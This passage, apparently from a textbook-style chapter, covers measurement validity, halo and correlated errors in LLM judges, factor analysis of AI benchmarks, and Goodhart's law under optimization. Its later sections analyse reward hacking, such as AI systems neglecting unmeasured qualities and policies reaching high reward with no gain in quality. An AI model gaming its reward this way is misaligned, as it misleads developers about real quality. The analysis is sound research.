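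| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

If both methods measured courtesy, the two courtesy scores should correlate well above zero, and more strongly than courtesy by one method does with honesty by the other. Preferably, they should also correlate more strongly than courtesy and honesty do within a single method. With three or more traits, the traits should also relate to each other in the same pattern under each method. Here the two courtesy scores correlate at 0.13, slightly less than the 0.14 between classmates' ratings of honesty and the word test for courtesy. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74,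 almost as high as the reliability of either rating, so the children seem to have rated one another mostly as good or bad.

The word test's low reliability partly explains the low correlation, since a test with inconsistent results can't correlate strongly with anything else. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without specific error. This raises the courtesy correlation from 0.13 to 0.27, but it also raises the 0.74 correlation to 0.91.

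A measure can also fail by correlating too well with something else. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of social intelligence whose subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with mental-alertness subtests of the same format, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

### Halo in language-model judges

Developers now often use a language model as the grader, or *judge*. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judges on a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The judges compared chatbots' answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, so each would have looked like an excellent scale on its own.

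By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these correlations don't prove a halo effect, because better chatbots may well be better on most criteria. Another possible problem is that the marks for the five criteria left between 26% and 90% of the variance in the judges' overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge and the setup. The judges were apparently responding to something other than the criteria, or responding inconsistently.

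Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges mark 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. After a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality and each judge's severity, the marks for different skills still correlated at 0.26 on average. This leftover correlation, called halo, also appears in human marks. When judges and two trained humans marked the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the figures change a lot with the method of calculation. Asking for each skill in a separate request cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

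Asking the same judge for the same mark again helps much less, because the judge repeats its consistent mistakes. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two runs were enough to make a judge's marks highly repeatable. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical gap between two trained humans. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges that gave almost the same verdicts on a second run but were severely biased by the order of the two answers.

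Correlations also don't reveal an error that is the same for every answer. All twelve of Sunkavalli's judges correlated between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Such an error doesn't affect how a single judge ranks the answers, but it can change whether a student who needs 600 points passes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

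If one judge has a halo, the obvious remedy is to add judges from other developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The errors of two models correlated at 0.39 on average. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

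k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the worked example at the start of this section, ρ is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so five scores are worth 2.8 independent ones and the limit is 5.

This looks much like the Spearman–Brown formula, in which a higher correlation between scores means a more reliable average, but here the correlation is between errors, and a higher one means a worse average. You can't tell from the scores alone how much of their agreement comes from shared errors.

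All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of these errors are debatable, since a judge that gives the answer chosen by 45 of 100 people isn't clearly wrong. But on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

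A panel can still help when its members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them.

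More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did little to improve the accuracy of Kohli's panel. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and nine independent judges. In *From Many Voices to One*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2025) instead try to model the causes of shared error, such as answer length, separately from quality. Their method relies on the kind of extra assumption that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires, and its results depend on whether that assumption is right.

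The same overlap appears in other tasks. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

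*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest evidence, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Part of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would give the right answer and be marked wrong together. If the pattern holds for newer models, though, replacing a panel's members with better ones will make each vote more accurate but the votes less independent.

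People and models can share errors too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested predictors that used only the surface form of answers. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. A model judge could therefore agree with people fairly often by responding to the same surface features, without recognizing which answer was better.

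Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, got better marks than they deserved. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks when they correctly answered questions the judge got wrong.

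## Do AI benchmarks measure one general ability?

Developers test language models on *benchmarks*, which are sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A table of many models' scores on many benchmarks looks like Spearman's table of schoolboys. Researchers have run factor analyses on such tables since at least 2023, when Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 models, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests.

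Larger and newer collections of scores give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and medicine. In this dataset, WILD, one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they are expensive to run and have extra settings to choose.

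These percentages are higher than the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. But models differ from one another far more than the people in a typical study do. WILD includes tiny models and large commercial ones, and a sample of people that mixed toddlers with adults would also show a very strong general factor.

### How many factors to keep

*Parallel analysis* is the usual way to decide on the number of factors. Each possible factor has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much variance it captures, with one benchmark's variance as the unit. For 12 benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. If the benchmarks were unrelated and we had unlimited data, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a finite sample, some benchmarks correlate by chance, so the largest eigenvalues exceed 1 even for random numbers. The analyst therefore generates many random tables of the same size as the real one, and keeps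 a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues in the same position.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran this test on 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (the same model can appear more than once, with different reasoning settings), using scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Only one factor passed. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, well above the 1.79 for random data, while the next was 0.91, below the corresponding 1.57.

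Parallel analysis kept more factors in other samples, including up to three in WILD. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five for 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. With so many models, random eigenvalues all lie close to 1, so even a weak factor can be kept. But thousands of these models are variants of a few base models, so the sample contains much less independent information than the same number of unrelated models would.

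*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most factors, with eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including "Domain QA" and "Precision & fidelity". Instead of parallel analysis, the researchers used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is far too lenient for a table of this shape, since random scores would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. The eight factors aren't just noise, though, because they changed little when the researchers left out 30% of the models.

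Maimon and colleagues also required the factors to be uncorrelated. This splits whatever is common to all the tasks among several factors, so their method could not have shown a general factor above the eight skills even if there was one.

A *bifactor* model allows for both kinds by making each question depend on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared this structure with five others, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred the bifactor model because it did well on both of their main criteria. A model with a single general factor was worse at predicting held-out answers. A model with six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, predicted the answers just as well as the bifactor model but fitted the correlations worse, because it doesn't allow for links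 between benchmarks.

Some questions were more closely related than even the bifactor model could explain. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible models still fitted well. A benchmark's name is therefore an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common.

### One factor, but better predictions with three

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which test professional work or the use of tools over many steps. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear, and seven of the eight remaining benchmarks showed a similar one. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three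 factors, but those methods were less accurate overall.

So parallel analysis found one factor, but using three gave better predictions. Zhu argues that both tests can be right because they have different standards for keeping a factor, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 12 benchmarks form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.85 within a group and 0.75 between groups. There are two factors by construction, and the eigenvalues are 9.75, 0.75 and ten of 0.15. Parallel analysis would discard the second factor however many models we tested, because its threshold for a second factor is always above 1. Yet the second factor improves prediction. The average of eleven benchmarks explains 78% of the variance in the twelfth, while separate averages for the two groups explain 82%.

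The gain in Zhu's data might also come from unequal weighting. Using three factors lets the prediction weight the benchmarks unequally, which a plain average doesn't do, and this can help even if there is only one factor. Either way, the result doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. They separated from the others only when Zhu extracted three factors, more than parallel analysis supported, and the extra factors helped to predict the academic benchmarks too.

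### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one dimension accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, the highest of these percentages. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

Part of the reason is that Krakauer used principal components analysis, whose components also pick up variance that belongs to only one benchmark. As Kearns explains, using them as a model of common ability amounts to assuming that benchmarks have no errors of their own, such as trouble with the format of the questions. If K benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component accounts for

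(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the total variance, but the common factor accounts for only r. For five benchmarks that correlate at 0.5, this is 60% instead of 50%. For five unrelated benchmarks it is 20%, although they have nothing in common. The difference shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows, and for the 163 tasks in WILD it hardly matters.

Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare because they can be shares of different totals. Kearns found that the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, which leaves out everything specific to one task. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report is a share of all the variance.

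Krakauer split the models by release date and analyzed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer connects this decline, the "fall" in the paper's title, with the arrival of reasoning models, which are especially good at some tasks, and concludes that AI abilities are becoming more diverse.

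The sample is too small to support this. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, so 64% is close to what noise would produce. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor. Models released within a few months of each other also differ less in overall strength, so their particular strengths and weaknesses account for a larger share of the variance. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a single sample, the first component stayed above 90%. In Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026, the first component still accounted for 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks.

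Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor, but removing the component makes negative correlations unavoidable. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. High scores on some benchmarks must therefore be offset by low scores on others, which makes the average correlation about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, while school mathematics and graduate science correlated at −0.80.

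### A factor across models may not exist inside any of them

All these analyses compare models with one another, so they don't show that an individual model contains anything like a general ability, just as differences between people don't show how one person's mind works. The rival explanations for the correlations among human tests have counterparts for AI benchmarks. Benchmark scores might also correlate because developers tend to improve everything at once.

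In an imaginary group of four models, each model's skill in coding or law depends only on how much training it gets in that subject. Two of the models have a small training budget and two have a large one.

| Model | Training budget | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Across the four models, coding and law correlate at 0.82, but only because both depend on the budget. Among models with the same budget, those better at coding are always worse at law. In this example, extra coding practice does nothing for law, and makes it worse if the budget is fixed, even though the correlation alone might suggest that it would help.

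Budget is only one of the influences that real models share. Newer models usually have better training data and methods as well as more computing power, and developers often use the same internet text. Researchers have tried to remove some of these influences statistically. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation on the five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In Zhu's data, controlling for release date lowered the general factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true change could be zero.

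Most of the correlation therefore remains after these adjustments. But parameter count and release date are crude proxies for everything that can make a model generally better. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

Kearns makes the strongest case against plain factor analysis of benchmark scores, arguing that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size and that size should be included explicitly. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* lets parameter count affect each factor and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the minimum and maximum. With both changes, Kearns found two large factors with 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a smaller one with 14%, instead of one dominant factor.

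Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion, but a comparison within the thesis suggests that the dominant factor broke up because the scale of the scores changed. With the S-shaped curve and no term for size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with the size term, so adding size made little difference. The new model predicted hidden tasks better than an approach based on principal components on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

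A factor that tracks model size may also be more than a proxy for size. Parameter count explained 47% of the variance in Kearns's general factor, leaving about half unexplained. And if making a model larger gives it a real general ability, the factor for that ability should track size. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose strongly and consistently with size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed. That result fits either one general ability that grows with scale or many separate abilities that all benefit from scale. To tell these apart, we need to know what happens when somebody improves a model in only one respect.

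### What happens when training targets one benchmark?

The reasoning about drilling Spearman's schoolboys applies here too. An improvement in general ability should raise scores on all the benchmarks, while a gain specific to the targeted benchmark should leave the other scores unchanged, or lower them if the model loses other skills in exchange.

In a study by Hardy and colleagues, tuning models to follow instructions was associated with a large gain on the benchmark closest to its purpose, but no general improvement. That benchmark, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a word limit. The tuned models scored 1.82 points higher than other models on the IFEval factor, after adjustments for size and for who had submitted them. They scored 1.03 points lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark that requires reasoning through long stories, and 0.22 points lower on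 the general factor.

Hardy and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between following instructions and this looser kind of reasoning. The gain on IFEval was very stable when they repeated the analysis with different sets of questions, but the loss on MuSR was much less stable. More importantly, they compared models that different people had chosen to tune in different ways, so tuned and untuned models may differ in other ways that the adjustments missed.

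A controlled experiment would train copies of one model for different benchmarks, then test every copy on all the benchmarks. Correlations across existing models can't replace this experiment. In the coding and law example, they would have predicted a benefit that didn't exist.

### Putting every model on one scale

Despite these doubts, several groups summarize a model's capability in a single number. The most ambitious attempt Zhu describes is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (December 2025), which puts 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need scores on all 38. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is, which lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

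A standard formula for this kind of scale comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance for a question of difficulty 2. Because the formula gives each model only one ability, it can't predict that model X will do better than model Y on one question and worse on another.

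Krumdick and colleagues tested how much accuracy this simplification loses. They fitted one version with a single ability and another with several, then used a model's answers to well-chosen questions to predict its scores on tasks it had not yet taken. After 16 questions, the two versions predicted about equally well, and the one with several abilities was off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the version with several abilities was more accurate on every task. A single number is therefore a good summary when we know little about a model, but it leaves out useful information once we know more.

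It is also unreliable for picking the best model. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, and their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of the new ranking.

But a more complicated summary isn't always better. Maimon and colleagues compared several summaries with models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The average of their eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those ratings. The plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86, and a single benchmark of questions that require combining several documents reached 0.97. The comparison covered only 13 models, though, and because that benchmark was the best of 44 tasks, its high correlation is probably partly luck.

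Zhu recommends that people choosing a model compare models released at about the same time. Release date explained about half of the variance in the general factor, so a ranking that mixes old and new models mostly shows which ones are newer. Zhu also recommends continuing to publish the separate benchmark scores, since they contain information the overall index misses.

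## What happens in theory when the combined score is optimized?

The mildest way to optimize a score is to pick the highest-scoring item from an existing set, as in best-of-n. Suppose a developer has 100 answers to a question and shows users the one with the highest average mark. How good will that answer be?

This calculation assumes that quality and the errors follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the variances from the earlier example: 1 for quality, 0.25 for the error shared by all scores, and 1 for the error specific to each score. If a score's correlation with quality is ρ, an answer's expected quality is ρ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected quality of 2.51ρ. In the earlier example,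 ρ was 0.667 for one score, 0.830 for the average of five, and 0.894 for the average of an unlimited number, which gives the middle row of this table. The other rows use the expected maximum of 10 and of 1,000 draws, 1.54 and 3.24.

| Answers to choose from | One score | Five scores | No limit | Perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 2.08 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
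| 1,000 | 2.16 | 2.69 | 2.90 | 3.24 |

Choosing from more answers raises the average quality of the chosen answer in every column. With five scores, the answer with the highest combined score out of 1,000 is better on average than the answer chosen from 100 using a perfect measure.

The winner's score overstates its quality, though. With five scores, the winning average is about 3.02, made up of 2.08 points of quality, 0.52 of shared error and 0.42 of specific error. With unlimited scores, it is 2.80, made up of 2.24 points of quality and 0.56 of shared error. Adding scores removes the specific error but slightly increases the winner's shared error. In this model, the proportions stay the same however many answers the developer searches, so quality keeps rising with the score and overoptimization never happens.

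### Why the top scorers are usually different people

Even so, the answer with the highest score is often not the best one. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives several examples. The players with the fastest recorded tennis serves are very good, but they aren't the best of their time. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and don't play in the NBA. On a scatter plot, two correlated variables form a rough ellipse, and because its end is rounded, the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

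Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and 500 are 3 above it. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above it, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, although the average member of the smaller group is richer. Someone who knows only how intelligent each person is and has to bet on one of them should still choose the most intelligent.

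Lewis also writes that if one variable explains half the variance of another, someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on the first should be only 2 above it on the second. That is true for a correlation of 0.5, which explains a quarter of the variance. Explaining half the variance requires a correlation of about 0.71, which gives an expected value about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

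The average of five scores in the table also correlates less strongly with quality among the top-scoring answers. The correlation is 0.83 across all answers, 0.42 among the top 1% by score, and 0.32 among the top 0.01%. But average quality is 2.2 in the top 1% and 3.3 in the top 0.01%. The score selected these answers very well, though someone who looked only at the correlations within these groups might conclude that it had stopped working.

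### When extreme errors are common

All this depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. The *tail* of a distribution is its extreme end, and a *heavy tail* is one in which extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that whether strong selection works can depend on the tail of the error distribution.

In this example, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exponential error has a mean of 0.1. The third error follows a *power law*, exceeding any x of at least 0.1 with probability (0.1/x)³. Quality is independent of the error in each case, and its correlation with the score is 0.94, 0.94 and 0.96 respectively. The table gives the average quality of the selected candidates.

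| Candidates selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 89,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Top 1 in 1.2 million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Comparing a perfect candidate (quality 1) with a worthless one (quality 0) shows why the columns differ. If the cutoff is a score of 11, the perfect candidate needs an error above 10 and the worthless one needs an error above 11. Under the power law, the perfect candidate is then only (11/10)³ = 1.33 times as likely to get in, compared with 1,331 times at a cutoff of 1.1. With exponential errors, this ratio is about 22,000 at any cutoff above 1, so stricter selection has no further effect. With normal errors, the ratio keeps growing as the cutoff rises.

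The 2024 essay *Too Much Good News is Bad News* gives an everyday example of a company that tests a change to its product and measures effects to within one percentage point. An improvement of 2% is persuasive, but an improvement of 50% probably means that someone set up the experiment wrongly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a *weak* Goodhart's law when the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the top candidates, and a *strong* one when it becomes negative. The exponential column shows the weak law and the power-law column shows the strong one. Heavy tails can also help. In their results, if quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1. For example, suppose quality exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and error exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴. Quality is then 100 times as likely as error to exceed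 100.

As a rule of thumb for selecting safely, they also suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.9 that is about half of them, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a rough guide to one kind of error. In the power-law column, it would require keeping at least the top 30%, but average quality keeps rising until only about the top 8% are kept. With normal errors, there is no reason to limit how selective one is.

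Averaging several measures makes large errors rarer, but the error distribution still has a heavy tail. Suppose each of five measures has its own independent error, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that one score in 1,000 is off by more than 10. The average of the five scores is off by that much about once in 20,000 cases, nearly always because of one enormous error. The median is off by more than 10 only if at least three of the scores are, which happens about once in 100 million cases. But neither the average nor the median reduces a heavy-tailed error that all five measures share.

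### When the error depends on quality

The analysis so far assumes that errors are independent of quality, which probably isn't true of a real grader. For instance, a grader that overrates confident answers may make its largest errors on answers that are confident and wrong.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal, and quality has the larger variance. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected quality of candidates with scores above a high cutoff m is approximately

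m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With variances of 1 and 0.25, this is 0.8m if the covariance is zero and 0.71m if it is 0.25. In both cases quality rises without limit as the cutoff rises, although its correlation with the score among the selected candidates falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign*. They use "strong" only for cases in which quality falls to its minimum, so the power-law column above is weak in their terms, because quality there falls back only to the overall average.

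Their second case is strong even by this definition. Quality follows an exponential distribution, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger for worse candidates. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error, which suggests poor quality, so the average quality of the selected candidates falls toward zero, its minimum. The score and quality can still be almost perfectly correlated across the population if most errors are small. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an example in which quality has no minimum and the expected quality of the winners falls without limit. The error in their example averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail gets heavier as quality gets worse.

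Dependence between quality and error can change the kind of result even when both tails are light, although the abstract of Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper suggests otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score has a normal error with a variance of 4 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, and no error for all others. No tail is heavy, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and those that score above 4 have an average of only 0.32. At much higher cutoffs the average rises toward 1 (*Catastrophic Goodhart* mistakenly gives the limit as 0), whereas with independent errors it would rise without limit.

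In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from this kind of result that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. The table supports their premise, because at the top 5% the three kinds of error give almost the same quality, and the one that later fails has the highest correlation. But they also hold that the strong version is plausibly the default, and the theorems show only that bad combinations of quality and error exist, not how common they are. Developers can also check quality with a held-out measure as the pressure rises and stop when that measure falls, though this fails if the held-out measure shares the error.

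### Does a KL penalty prevent this?

Training changes which answers the model gives, and the usual safeguard is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the reward is normally distributed under the starting model, the best use of a KL budget of d raises quality by ρ√(2d) standard deviations. As with best-of-n, quality rises in proportion to the correlation ρ and keeps rising as the budget grows.

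With heavy-tailed rewards the penalty can become almost worthless. Suppose the starting model's answers earn a reward above x with probability 1/x³. A new model could behave exactly like the old one 99% of the time, and otherwise give answers with rewards above 1,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10 points. Under the old model such answers had a probability of one in a billion, but because the new model gives them so seldom, the KL is only

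0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15.

A model whose reward exceeds a million on one in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points, and its KL is about 0.0003.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result, which doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. If the reward has a heavy tail and quality has a light one, some models earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL close to zero, while their average quality is no better than the starting model's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The proof shows only that such models exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality could still improve.

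They also prove that if the error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score unusually highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL of 13.35, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models were fairly small.

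Gao and colleagues found that gold scores fell under heavy optimization, which light tails alone can't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the scores probably fell because the errors depended on quality, but they also mention that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails.

A scale with a maximum, such as marks out of ten, rules out arbitrarily large errors, but it can also fail to distinguish good results from better ones. If a stock-trading system gets the same reward for a large profit as for an enormous one, the reward gives it no incentive to pursue the enormous one. A wrong answer can also still get full marks.

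### Rewarding only part of the work

Selection and KL penalties deal with probabilities, but people who want a higher score decide where to put their effort. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but can't easily measure the builder's courtesy and attention to detail.

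In their model, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided among tasks. An owner who pays a fixed fee can therefore get a sensible division by asking for it. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on anything else costs the builder money, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless by assumption, so the fixed fee is better than any bonus.

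This version is extreme, because it assumes that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another. Their more general model uses the example of a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus per point of the test score is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on basic skills adds to that marginal cost. Suppose that B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, because the two tasks compete for time, the best bonus is 0.5. If C₁₂ is −0.5, because teaching the basics makes teaching thinking easier, the best bonus is 1.5. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and B₂ is 3, the best bonus is −0.5, which means the school should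 reduce the teacher's pay as test scores rise.

The correlation between the two skills across teachers doesn't appear in this formula. Even if the best teachers teach both very well, a bonus for one could still make every teacher neglect the other.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. They prove that an AI system with limited effort that responds to an incomplete evaluation will put less than the ideal amount of effort into the qualities the evaluation misses. Suppose an answer has two equally valuable qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system gives the unmeasured quality half the weight it should have. The system then spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, and the total value is 5% below the maximum. If the weight is a tenth of what it should be, the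 loss is 23%. Either result could still be a big improvement on the untrained system.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as developers give AI systems more tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create 55 things to get right and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. This assumes every interaction needs its own check, but a test of whether the finished program works may cover many at once.

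*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a harsher result about rewarding only some of the things that matter. In its example, the total value of a website that recommends content is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. An algorithm rewarded only for revenue and engagement shifts resources toward them, and the total rises to its maximum of 20 when all four reach 5. The algorithm keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

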